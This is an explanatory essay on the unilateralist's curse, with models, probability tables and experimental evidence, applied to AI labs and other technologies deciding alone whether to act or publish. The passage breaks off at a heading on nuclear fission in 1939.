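# The Unilateralist's Curse in Safety-Motivated Technology Decisions

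## What is the unilateralist's curse, and how large is the bias?

The unilateralist's curse is a bias towards action that arises when several actors share a goal, any one of them can take a consequential step alone, and each may misjudge the step's effects. The step goes ahead if even one of them judges it favourably, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for the group. Harmful steps therefore go ahead too often, even though every member means well.

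If ten organisations share a goal and each independently judges difficult proposals correctly 90% of the time, the chance that all ten recognise a proposal that would set the goal back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. There is therefore about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead with it. This example comes from *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign against the mistreatment of AI systems that might have morally significant mental states. In the essay, nine organisations rightly decide to wait, but the tenth turns the subject into a national political fight before the science is ready. To bring the group's risk below 10%, each organisation would need to be right about 99% of the time. If the ten followed a majority vote instead, they would take the harmful step in about one in 7,000 such cases.

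The standard account is Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or block an initiative regardless of what the others think. An initiative can be anything that affects other people, such as publishing a result, releasing an altered organism or starting a research programme.

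The curse requires more than this freedom to act alone. The actors must share the aim of going ahead only if the initiative serves the common good. They must judge this separately and fallibly, and each must act on its own judgement without allowing for what the others may have concluded. One actor must also be enough, so that once somebody has published, everybody else's restraint makes no difference. One hypothetical case in the paper meets all these conditions. Each of twenty technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, so the temperature falls anyway. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments on how people decide in such situations, cites a real case in which a single team synthesised the horsepox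 virus and published its genome, where other researchers might have refrained for fear of misuse.

Decisions about AI can have the same structure. An AI paradigm is a broad way of building AI, defined by its architecture (how the parts of the system fit together) and its training method. A lab might judge one paradigm safer than its rivals, for instance because people could inspect or correct the resulting systems more easily, and so want the whole field to build on it. This would give the lab a reason to publish results or spend money to make that paradigm work, although doing so could also bring powerful AI closer for everyone.

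### The model

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg model N actors considering the same initiative. Its true value, V*, is what it would contribute to the common good, and nobody knows this value. Each actor's estimate equals V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero and holds back otherwise.

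Take an initiative that would do harm, so that V* is negative. An actor holds back as long as its error is no larger than −V*, since only a bigger error would lift the estimate above zero. The probability of this is F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N actors hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. What remains is the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead:

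P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and V* is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error of judgement. A single actor would then wrongly go ahead 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 49.9% with four actors, 57.8% with five and 82.2% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues say the chance passes 50% at four actors, which is true to within rounding. The table also includes a milder and a more serious harm.

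| Actors able to act alone | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

Where the individual risk is small, as in the last column, the group's risk at first grows almost in proportion to the number of actors, so ten actors run about nine times the risk of one. The growth later slows because P cannot exceed 1. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper that preceded the article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that P approaches 1 as N increases, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm is greater than that limit. In that case, no actor will ever make a big enough mistake to act.

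Every actor in the model cares only about the common good, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, so the average estimate is right. The bias comes entirely from the rule that the action goes ahead if any one actor chooses it. Under that rule, one actor's overly optimistic estimate can trigger the action even if everyone else is too pessimistic.

For good initiatives, the same rule makes a group less likely than a lone actor to miss the opportunity. If V* is +1, a lone actor wrongly passes it up 15.9% of the time, but all five members of a group of five do so only about once in 10,000 cases. The working paper notes in a footnote that one mistaken actor is enough to cause a harm, whereas the group loses a benefit only if every actor is mistaken.

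The balance between these two effects depends on which initiatives come along. Suppose half of them are worth +1 and half −1. A lone actor who follows its own estimates gains an average of 0.34 per initiative for the common good. Five actors who can each act alone gain 0.21, and ten gain only 0.09. All the actors are equally well-meaning and competent, but each one added after the second leaves the group worse off. Five actors who decided by majority vote would gain 0.47.

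These percentages give the chance that someone starts an initiative if it is harmful, not the chance that it is harmful. No one can measure V* or the spread of the errors for a decision such as whether to publish a new training method. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the model is more useful for working out which circumstances make the bias large.

### What changes the size

Accuracy matters a great deal because the chance of a wrongful start depends on the size of the harm relative to the typical error. If all five actors halve the spread of their errors, a harm of −1 becomes as easy to recognise as a harm of −2 was before, and the chance of a wrongful start falls from 57.8% to 10.9%. The essay on digital minds includes a similar calculation for its ten organisations. If inside and outside critics together could cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance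 that the group escapes the curse would rise from about 35% to about 74%. That improvement is an assumption made for the example, and how much such criticism helps in practice is an open question.

The curse therefore does the most damage when the harm is real but about the same size as the uncertainty. It does little when an initiative is plainly terrible, since hardly anyone will misjudge it, or when the harm is trivial. With five actors and normal errors, the expected loss (the harm multiplied by the chance that somebody brings it about) is 0.42 at V* = −0.5, peaks at about 0.58 near V* = −1, and falls to 0.22 at V* = −2. In a reply to the article, Armstrong (2016) argued that societies often put individual bias and error to good use, for example in courts and markets, and so keep the effects of the curse manageable. He made an exception for tail risks (small probabilities of extreme outcomes),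 under-regulated areas and new technologies. This exception fits the figures fairly well. People have little experience from which to estimate a rare disaster or an untried technology, and if their errors are large, someone with good intentions may mistake even a very harmful initiative for a beneficial one.

Of the model's assumptions, independence is the one real groups are least likely to satisfy. Actors who never speak to each other may still make the same mistakes because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, they may rely on shared evidence, concepts and methods, which push their judgements in the same direction. This presumably applies to AI researchers who read the same papers and use the same benchmarks.

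Adding actors raises the risk less when their errors are shared. Suppose five actors have the same error in their estimates half the time and independent errors the other half. For V* = −1, the chance of a wrongful start is then the average of 15.9% (shared error) and 57.8% (independent errors), or about 37%. For ten actors it is about 49%, compared with 82% if their errors are always independent. If the actors always share the same error, the curse disappears, and the group is as likely to start wrongly as a single actor.

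Correlated errors make the curse milder, but they also remove much of the benefit of consulting the other actors, because a vote can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. If five independent actors decide by majority, they wrongly approve an initiative with V* = −1 only 3.1% of the time. If they all make the same judgment half the time and judge independently the rest of the time, the figure is 9.5%. An actor therefore learns little from the agreement of four colleagues if all five learned the subject from the same source.

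The simple model leaves out differences between actors. The essay on digital minds points out that the more error-prone members of a group will take undesirable steps more often and are also likely to carry them out badly, which adds to the damage. Members with a greater appetite for risk will act more often too. People also tend to overrate their own ideas, and the person who takes an initiative has often thought of it. The working paper reasonably treats this optimism as separate from the curse, since an optimistic actor would go wrong even with no one else around. General pessimism could offset the curse for a while, but the risk keeps growing with the number of actors as long as one of them may still overestimate the benefits by enough to act.

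The problem is milder when an initiative can be undone, but it does not vanish. Bostrom and colleagues mention the resources needed to undo a mistake, the harm that may occur before anyone notices it, and the possibility of a wasteful tug-of-war between actors who disagree. Publication cannot be undone, since nobody can withdraw knowledge that others have already absorbed.

The curse also applies when actors disagree about when to act rather than whether to, as they often do. If ten labs all expect to publish a method eventually but disagree about when the world will be ready for it, the lab with the earliest date in mind determines when the method becomes public.

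### Auctions and juries

Economists knew a version of this problem, the winner's curse, long before the unilateralist's curse was named. In an auction for something whose value is uncertain but the same for every buyer, such as the right to drill for oil in an unexplored area, the winner has probably paid too much. Robert Wilson gave the first rigorous analysis in 1969. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) reviews his work. If two companies each commission a geological survey, and each survey yields the true value of the oil plus an independent error, the company with the higher estimate bids more and wins. The winner then learns that the other company's estimate was lower, which means the oil is on average worth less than the winner's own survey suggested.

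Evidence for the winner's curse comes from real oil leases as well as from theory. In 1971 E. C. Capen and colleagues argued that the winners of offshore drilling leases tended to be the bidders who had overestimated the reserves the most. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter later compared companies that already owned a neighbouring tract, and so knew more about the oil, with companies that did not. Theory implies that the less informed companies should break even on average but lose money when the neighbours chose not to bid, and Hendricks and Porter found this pattern in their data. The unilateralist is in a closely similar position, because when better-informed parties could have acted and did not, their inaction is evidence about the value of acting.

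The two curses differ in who bears the loss. A company that overbids loses its own money, and after enough bad leases it has every reason to bid lower. The harm from a unilateral initiative falls on everyone, and the actor responsible may never learn that the initiative was a mistake. The curses also differ in what triggers the error. The highest bidder wins an auction however low the bids are, unless the seller has set a minimum price, whereas a unilateralist acts only if it estimates that the initiative's value is above zero. A group can therefore avoid the unilateralist's curse when even its most optimistic member's estimate is not above zero.

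Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, seems at first to contradict the unilateralist's curse, because it shows that larger groups make better decisions under certain conditions, whereas in the model of the curse they make worse ones. If the members of a group face a question with a right and a wrong answer, each is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and their errors are independent, then the chance that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

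When anyone can act alone, the decision depends on the highest estimate in the group. That estimate becomes less reliable as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with an extreme error. The majority view and the average estimate become more reliable, because individual errors tend to cancel. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten estimates typically misses the true value by about 0.3, while the highest of the ten is on average 1.5 above it. For twenty estimates, these figures are about 0.2 and 1.9.

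### How many must agree

Economists have worked out the effects of rules that fall between letting anyone act and following the majority. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), analysed groups that approve a project once a certain number of members favour it. One approval is enough in a polyarchy, while everyone must approve under what later authors call unanimity. Requiring more approvals leads the group to accept fewer bad projects but also to reject more good ones.

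A unilateralist situation is a polyarchy that arises without anyone designing it. The next table applies the earlier assumptions to a group of five and varies how many members must agree.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance of starting a harmful initiative (V* = −1) | Chance of missing a good one (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
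| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Going from one required approval to two helps the most, cutting wrongful starts by more than two thirds while adding almost no missed opportunities. For the ten organisations, requiring two to agree would lower the risk from 65% to 26%. That is still high, and it matters because many projects need a few participants but not a majority. The essay on digital minds gives the example of a political movement that any two advocates could start together. Similarly, a lab that needs one funder and one supplier of computing power cannot act quite alone, but two or three optimists are enough for it to proceed.

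Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, tested the theory on 609 mutual funds that made more than 150,000 decisions to buy stocks between late 2004 and early 2007. Some funds let each manager buy independently, some required the managers to agree, and some had a single manager. To measure errors, Csaszar compared each fund's purchases with 100,000 random portfolios that the fund could have bought. Funds in which one manager's approval sufficed bought about 26 stocks a quarter, while those that required agreement bought about 16. The former made significantly more errors of commission (buying stocks that then fell) and fewer errors of omission (passing over stocks that then rose).

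This is good evidence that the mechanism operates outside the model, in a setting where luck obscures most other influences, but the evidence is limited. Only 52 of the funds let their managers act independently, and organisational structure explained very little of the variation in errors between funds. Funds with a single manager fell in between, as the theory predicts, but not by a statistically significant margin. Fund managers also learn of their mistakes quickly and clearly, which actors who release a new technology seldom do.

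Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, asked what an outside observer would conclude about a group's preferences from its choices. A polyarchy, in which any member can accept a project alone, behaves roughly like the member most favourable to the project, while a group that requires unanimity behaves roughly like the least favourable. In one of their examples, two risk-neutral members face a bet that pays +10 or −10 with equal chances. The pair treats the bet like a certain loss of 2.5 if both must agree, but like a certain gain of 4.4 if either can accept alone. In the second case, an observer would conclude that the pair is risk-seeking.

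### Spoilers

The bottom row of the second table is the reverse of the first one. When something good needs everyone's participation, any member can prevent it by refusing, so the outcome depends on the member with the most pessimistic estimate. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would have released if everything had wept for him. One giantess did not, so he stayed among the dead. Other examples are a treaty that takes effect only if all its signatories ratify it and a committee that cannot meet unless every member attends.

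Formally, this is the same problem with the sign reversed. Five actors who must all agree to an initiative worth +1 fail to carry it out 57.8% of the time, although each is as well-meaning and accurate as before. Bostrom and colleagues therefore count the spoiler as a case of the unilateralist's curse, and their proposed remedy, the principle of conformity, applies to unilateral blocking as well as unilateral action.

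Requiring every lab to consent before any lab proceeds would prevent nearly all wrongful starts, but it would give the decision to the most pessimistic lab. An agreement that all labs pause has the same weakness, because it needs every lab to take part and a single refusal can block it. Whether a lab is a potential unilateralist or a potential spoiler depends on which outcome requires every lab to take part.

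It is sometimes better to let people act alone. The essay on digital minds gives two such cases: when the possible harm is minor and easy to reverse, and when the actor bears the downsides while everyone shares the benefits. Much ordinary research fits one of these cases, and requiring unanimity there would mostly stop good work.

### When interests or aims differ

The curse differs from the prisoner's dilemma, with which it is easily confused. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players have conflicting interests. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. They can know everything about the game and each other and still defect, so the remedy is to change the incentives, for instance with an enforceable contract or a penalty.

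Actors in a unilateralist situation have no such conflict, because they all gain or lose together. If they could learn V*, they would agree, and the harmful initiative would not happen. Pooling information or asking the others what they think can therefore work here, though it would be useless in a prisoner's dilemma. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a critical commentary on the original article, objects for a related reason to informal accounts that treat the curse as a collective action problem. The formal result depends on actors taking their own estimates at face value, and actors who reason more carefully need not be affected as much.

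The working paper distinguishes two ways in which a self-interested actor can harm the common good: its interests may diverge from everyone else's, or it may overestimate how much it would gain from the initiative. A lab that advances a new paradigm partly because it believes the paradigm is safer and partly because it hopes to sell the result is vulnerable to both diverging interests and honest error. Better information would then solve only part of the problem.

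Actors may also differ in what they want without competing for anything. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, and Bostrom and colleagues presume that some vetoes reflect national interests, while others may come from different estimates of what serves the common good. These two sources of disagreement look alike from the outside. The formulas also treat them the same way, because Csaszar and Eklund's polyarchy follows its most favourable member even when the members differ in taste and nobody has made a mistake.

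For AI, this limits what an observer can infer when one lab goes ahead while others hold back. The lab may have overestimated the safety of its approach, which would be the curse. Or it may agree with the others about the likely consequences but care more about benefits that arrive soon, or less about a small chance of disaster. One test is whether the labs would still disagree if they all knew exactly what the initiative would do. If so, they have different goals, and correcting for the most optimistic estimate will not resolve their disagreement.

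## Do careful actors avoid the bias?

The figures so far are for actors who take their own estimates at face value and go ahead whenever an estimate is above zero. A careful actor would remember that others face the same choice, and that its own choice matters only if all the others hold back. In theory, actors who reason this way avoid much of the bias even without communicating. But they still make many mistakes, and people in experiments seem to do only part of this reasoning.

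### What it means to be decisive

Suppose fifteen scientists have independently found the same dangerous result, and each must decide without consulting the others whether to publish it. At the outset, publication is equally likely to be good or bad overall. Each scientist forms an impression of which it is, and each impression has a 75% chance of being right. One scientist has a favourable impression and is inclined to publish.

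Her choice matters only if none of the other fourteen publishes, because otherwise the result will be public anyway. She can therefore ask what publication would be worth in that case. If the others simply follow their impressions, the case arises only when all fourteen formed an unfavourable impression, and each of those impressions is as reliable as hers.

Her own impression makes it three times as likely that publication is good as that it is bad. One unfavourable impression from someone else brings the odds back to even, and a second lowers the chance that publication is good to 25%. If all fourteen others have unfavourable impressions, the chance is about one in 1.6 million. She should therefore stay silent, even though her own evidence favours publishing. She doesn't know whether the others have declined, but she assumes they have because her choice has no effect otherwise.

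This argument comes from *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, which adapts a model of jury voting from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In game theory, a set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player could do better by changing strategy alone. When there are three or more scientists and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the rule "publish if your impression is favourable" is not an equilibrium, because each scientist does better by breaking it if everyone else follows it. The curse therefore has its full strength only among actors who don't consider what it would mean if the others held back.

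Bidders in auctions face the same problem and have a similar remedy, called bid shading. As Bostrom and colleagues explain, a rational bidder for oil offers less than the value it estimates from its own survey. It bases the bid on the value it would expect the oil to have if it won, since it pays only then. The correction grows with the number of rivals. If survey errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the higher of two surveys overshoots the true value by 0.56 on average, and the highest of four by 1.03.

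### How much caution is enough

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious actors should be in a version of their model where initiatives vary in true value. The true values and the errors in actors' estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so good and bad initiatives are equally common. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. If two actors can each act alone, each should go ahead only if its own estimate is above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

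With two actors, one whose estimate is exactly 0.54 should first halve it to 0.27, because in this model error affects an estimate as much as true value does. It should then assume that its choice is decisive, meaning that the other actor's estimate fell below 0.54. This lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero, so the actor has no reason to prefer acting to holding back, though a higher estimate would justify acting.

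With four actors and a harm of −1, the threshold of 1 cuts the chance of a wrongful start from 49.9% to 8.8%. It also makes the group miss an initiative worth +1 about 6% of the time, while actors who took their estimates at face value would almost never miss it. On these assumptions, the threshold is still well worth using. A lone actor gains an average of 0.28 per initiative, four actors who follow their own estimates gain 0.23, and four who apply the threshold gain 0.33. Four actors who pooled their estimates would gain 0.36, so the threshold achieves most of the benefit of full communication without requiring the actors to communicate.

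The same reasoning applies in reverse to spoilers, actors whose refusal would block something good. A spoiler should suppose that everyone else is willing, which is evidence in favour of going ahead. One of four potential spoilers should refuse only if its estimate of the value is below −1. Being careful can therefore mean doing more. If the other conditions of the model hold, a lab that alone could sink an agreement among four should go along with it despite moderate doubts.

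How cautious an actor should be also depends on how cautious the others are. The threshold of 0.54 assumes that both actors use it. If one of them instead acts on any estimate above zero, its decision not to act is stronger evidence against the step, because it would have gone ahead on even slightly favourable evidence. The more careful actor should then raise its threshold to about 0.84, but its caution also achieves less, since the less careful actor may well take the step anyway.

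### Why holding back completely does not work

Although being decisive is bad news, a policy of all fifteen scientists staying silent whatever they think isn't an equilibrium either. Their silence would give no information about their impressions, so a scientist with a favourable impression would have only her own evidence to go on. That evidence gives a 75% chance that publication is good, so she should publish. The others can reason the same way, and if they all act on it, their silence becomes informative again and she should hold back.

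The solution in *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* is a mixed equilibrium, meaning that the scientists leave their choice partly to chance. Those with an unfavourable impression never publish. Those with a favourable one publish with some probability a, which has to make the others' silence exactly informative enough to cancel a single favourable impression. If publication is bad, a given colleague stays silent with probability 1 − 0.25a, and if it is good, with probability 1 − 0.75a. The silence of fourteen colleagues must therefore be three times as likely in the bad case as in the good one:

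((1 − 0.25a) / (1 − 0.75a))^14 = 3

This gives a value of about 0.15 for a, so a scientist who thinks publication would be good should publish only about 15% of the time. The following table compares the results with those of other ways of deciding, assuming that wrongly publishing and wrongly staying silent are equally bad.

| How the fifteen decide | A harmful paper appears | A good paper is lost |
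|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own impression | 99% | almost never |
| Each publishes 15% of the time if her impression is favourable | 43% | 18% |
| One scientist decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | under 2% | under 2% |

Careful reasoning more than halves the chance that a harmful paper is published, to 43%, which is still high. Averaged over good and bad papers, the fifteen careful scientists are wrong about 30% of the time, which is worse than leaving the choice to any one of them. A vote does much better because it uses all fifteen impressions, whereas scientists who cannot communicate have to guess what the others think.

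This result is less encouraging than that of the threshold model, in which four careful actors outperformed one. Actors in the threshold model know how favourable their estimates are, so they can hold back on weak evidence and act on strong evidence. The scientists' impressions are only favourable or unfavourable, and all are equally reliable, so they have no better way to be cautious than to decide at random whether to act, as if by tossing a weighted coin. Few people would do that. Caution therefore works best when actors can tell strong evidence from weak and act unilaterally only on the strongest.

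The number of scientists has little effect in this equilibrium. The chance of a harmful paper is about 44% with two scientists and settles near 42% as more join, because each becomes more reluctant to publish as the group grows. If scientists instead follow their own impressions, the chance approaches 100% as the group grows.

Accuracy and how bad each mistake is relative to the other matter much more. If impressions were right 90% of the time, a very large group would publish 24% of harmful papers and lose 8% of good ones. If accuracy stayed at 75% but a harmful publication were more than twice as bad as a missed opportunity, the scientists would want to be at least 70% sure a paper was good before anyone published it. The group would then publish 12% of harmful papers but lose 69% of good ones. When members cannot communicate, a higher threshold protects the group mainly by stopping it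 from acting.

An actor whose choice is decisive should sometimes go ahead anyway. Suppose three scientists have impressions that are right 60% of the time, and the potential benefit is so large that publication would be worthwhile even at a 10% chance of being good. If one scientist has a favourable impression and supposes that the other two have unfavourable ones, the chance that publication is good is still 40%. She should publish, although it will probably do harm, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

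### What the actors need to know

To make these calculations, actors must know how many others could act, how accurate everyone's judgement is, how common good and bad initiatives are, and that errors are independent. They must also know that the others know all this and will reason the same way, which game theorists call common knowledge. Without it, an actor can't tell whether the others' restraint reflects a poor opinion of the initiative or a general policy of caution.

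Real actors would probably go most wrong in judging their own accuracy, since someone who favours a step may also believe that they understand it better than others do. Even if they do, a few independent decisions against the step can outweigh their judgement. Suppose a lab's judgement is right 95% of the time and its rivals' judgements 75%, with good and bad initiatives equally common. If the lab favours a step and two rivals have independently decided against it, there is still a 68% chance that the step is good. A third refusal lowers the chance to 41%, which gives the lab reason to stop.

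Shared errors weaken this argument, as they weaken the evidence from a vote. But they give a lab that disagrees with the rest little reason to trust its own judgment, since it may have learned from the same sources and may have misread something the others read correctly.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can apply the method as the theory requires. People have a limited ability to calculate, and they seldom have a single number for the value of a real initiative that they could compare with a threshold. The paper also discusses a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, who proved that if rational people have the same prior beliefs and common knowledge of each other's probabilities, those probabilities must be equal. Talking would remove the curse if these conditions held in practice, but people start from different beliefs, and it is difficult to make everyone's honest opinion common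 knowledge.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives a more hopeful reading. Actors can draw the main lesson without identical starting beliefs, though these simplify the mathematics. Anyone who thinks the others are reasonably competent and have considered the same question should take their restraint as some evidence against acting. Even without knowing the exact threshold, a lab can see that this evidence should be stronger when ten others could have acted than when one could.

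Armstrong suggests that perfect rationality may not be needed, because institutions adapt to past problems and try to stop them from recurring. For example, states negotiating over something like geoengineering inevitably exchange information and estimates of the benefits, whether or not the negotiators have heard of the curse. This works where institutions already exist and have faced a similar problem. In a new field, actors have to rely more on their own judgement, so it matters how people actually decide.

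### How people decide

The most direct evidence comes from Lewis and colleagues, who ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments presented scenarios to professionals, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. In others, laypeople played games for money. In every case, any member of a group could impose an event on the whole group. The members shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

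Participants often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. This behaviour produces the curse. But participants also disliked the thought of being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and they sometimes declined to impose events that seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so on the whole they acted alone too often. Aversion to responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could impose the event and they knew that the stakes were high.

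The game in the fifth experiment is a numerical example of this. A prize is in box A or box B with equal probability, and the group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member receives a private hint pointing to one of the boxes, with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%. Before seeing the hint, members choose how reliable it must be for them to insist on B. A careful player in a large group should demand a very reliable hint, because insisting on B changes the outcome only when none of the other members had a strong enough reason to insist on it.

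Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, rebuilt this game as a computer simulation with players whose cut-offs approximate those of the real participants. For a prize of one cent, players in groups of three demand a hint that is about 76% reliable on average, and players in groups of fifty demand about 77%. The equilibrium cut-off, which follows from the rules of the game, rises from 74% to 97% between the same group sizes. The table shows how often a group would wrongly open box B when the prize is in box A, if all its members used the same cut-off.

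| Players | People's cut-off | Equilibrium cut-off | Wrong choice of B with people's cut-off | Wrong choice of B with equilibrium cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 74% | 17% | 19% |
| 5 | 76% | 82% | 26% | 16% |
| 10 | 76% | 89% | 45% | 12% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% | 93% | 6% |

Groups of three do about as well as the theoretical optimum, but groups of fifty do very badly. This is probably because people choose a confidence cut-off that feels sufficient and hardly adjust it for the number of others who could act. That cut-off happens to suit a group of three. The true error rates would be somewhat higher than those in the table, because cut-offs vary widely between people and the boldest members decide for the rest. Baldava puts the standard deviation of the cut-offs at 13.5 percentage points. All these figures for people are approximations fitted to the experimental data, so the pattern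 is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Careful players also do better here than the fifteen scientists did. At the equilibrium cut-off, fifty players wrongly open box B only 6% of the time and miss a prize in box B about 3% of the time. Hints in this game vary in strength, and in a large group somebody usually receives one that is nearly conclusive, so the players can wait for a hint that strong.

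### The fear of sole responsibility

In Baldava's version of the game, raising the prize from one cent to one dollar raises people's cut-off by 4.4 percentage points. Because the prize is the same in either box, a player who cared only about winning would base the cut-off on the probabilities alone. The extra caution fits Lewis and colleagues' finding that people avoid responsibility when more is at stake.

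Whether this caution helps depends on the size of the group, because the caution is fixed while the bias grows with the number of actors. With a prize of one dollar, people demand a hint that is about 80% reliable. For three players this is higher than the equilibrium cut-off of 74%, so they are too cautious and will miss some good opportunities. For five players it is almost exactly right. For fifty players it is far below the cut-off of 97%, and when the prize is in box A, the group will wrongly open box B more than 80% of the time.

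This fear is connected to the reasoning that theory recommends, because being solely responsible for an outcome means having been decisive. People who worry about being the only one to have acted are therefore thinking about the right case, although they are worrying about blame rather than considering the evidence in the others' restraint. The fear can serve as a crude substitute for the calculation, but it will fail where nobody would trace the harm to the actor. It may also fail where actors expect others to take the same step and so can expect to share the blame.

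Fear of blame can also do harm. Someone who is the only person able to act faces no unilateralist's curse, because there are no other estimates to take into account. They may still hold back from a worthwhile step because they fear being blamed if it goes wrong. An organisation that tried to reduce the curse by making people more afraid of blame would make this mistake more common.

### Juries and auctions

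Juries offer a different test of whether people can reason about cases where their own choice decides the outcome. If a conviction needs a unanimous vote, any juror can prevent it alone, so a vote to acquit resembles a unilateral step. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, and if they do, they presumably saw evidence of guilt. A juror with weak evidence of innocence may therefore have reason to vote to convict.

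Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that under a unanimity rule, juries of such strategic jurors can make both kinds of error often, and that the risk of convicting an innocent defendant may rise with the size of the jury. The example of the scientists illustrates this if staying silent is treated as a vote to convict. If jurors' impressions are right 75% of the time and guilt and innocence are equally likely, a jury of three convicts 11% of innocent defendants and a jury of twelve convicts 17%. A jury of twelve who voted according to their own impressions would convict almost no innocent defendants, but would also let most of the guilty go free.

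Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put people in an equivalent situation, in groups of three or six. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. This is roughly what the theory predicts, and it is hard to explain unless people were taking into account in some way that their vote would matter only if the others agreed. These votes are better evidence of careful reasoning than the cut-offs of players in groups of three, which may have been right by accident.

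Group verdicts fitted the theory less well. In the working paper *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions*, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) reported that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. They could explain both the individual votes and the verdicts with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes err. When one vote is enough to acquit, even occasional individual errors can change many verdicts.

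In unilateralist situations, a group of people who reason well most of the time can still act too often, because it takes only one lapse. Suppose the fifteen scientists follow the equilibrium, except that each one with an unfavourable impression publishes by mistake one time in twenty. The chance that a harmful paper appears then rises from 43% to 68%. The mathematics of the curse therefore applies to lapses in reasoning as well as to errors in judging the initiative.

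Companies in auctions seem to avoid the winner's curse better than people in laboratory games. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues (2003), which found the bidders impressively rational. Together with Capen's earlier evidence that companies overbid for oil leases, this suggests that experienced organisations can learn to allow for the curse. But oil companies bid repeatedly and employ specialists to value each tract, whereas a lab that publishes a new training method has few similar cases to learn from.

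### From experiments to laboratories

The experiments with professionals make it less plausible that expertise alone protects against the curse. However, AI researchers were only one of the groups that Lewis and colleagues studied, and participants answered questions about a scenario, so they lost nothing by choosing to wait. A lab that delays a product may lose revenue, staff or its lead over competitors, which gives it reasons to act that are unrelated to its estimate of the common good. This suggests that the experiments, if anything, understate how often real labs go ahead.

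Other differences could weaken or strengthen the bias. A lab's decision usually passes through several people, and internal review may catch errors that an individual would miss. If two colleagues must independently approve a step, neither can take it alone. But a group that shares a culture and an interest in the result may also share its errors, and each member may feel less responsible for a shared decision, which would weaken the one tendency that held participants back.

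The scenarios differ most from real life in what an actor knows about the others. In the experiments, participants know that other people face the same choice and have the same goal. A lab that considers advancing a new AI paradigm often sees only that its rivals are not pursuing it. Their inaction is evidence that the step would do harm only if they held back because they judged it harmful. They may instead lack the money, prefer a more profitable project or never have thought of it.

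Rivals' inaction is strong evidence against a step only if they are likely to have considered it. Suppose a lab judges a step to be good, its judgement is right 75% of the time, and four equally accurate rivals have not acted. Good and bad steps are equally common. If all four rivals considered the step and would have followed their own judgement, the chance that it is good is about 4%. That chance rises to 44% if each rival had a one in two chance of having considered the step, and to 66% if each had a one in five chance. It would therefore help the lab to find out whether its rivals considered the step before it draws conclusions from their inaction.

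## What happened when one group decided alone in other technologies?

Outsiders can seldom tell at the time whether a rival held back because it thought a step was harmful or for some unrelated reason. Letters, interviews and committee records sometimes reveal the reason later, as they do for nuclear fission and the synthesis of horsepox virus. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, has no such history yet, but economists have studied it in laboratory experiments and start-ups are trying to sell it.

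### Nuclear fission in 1939

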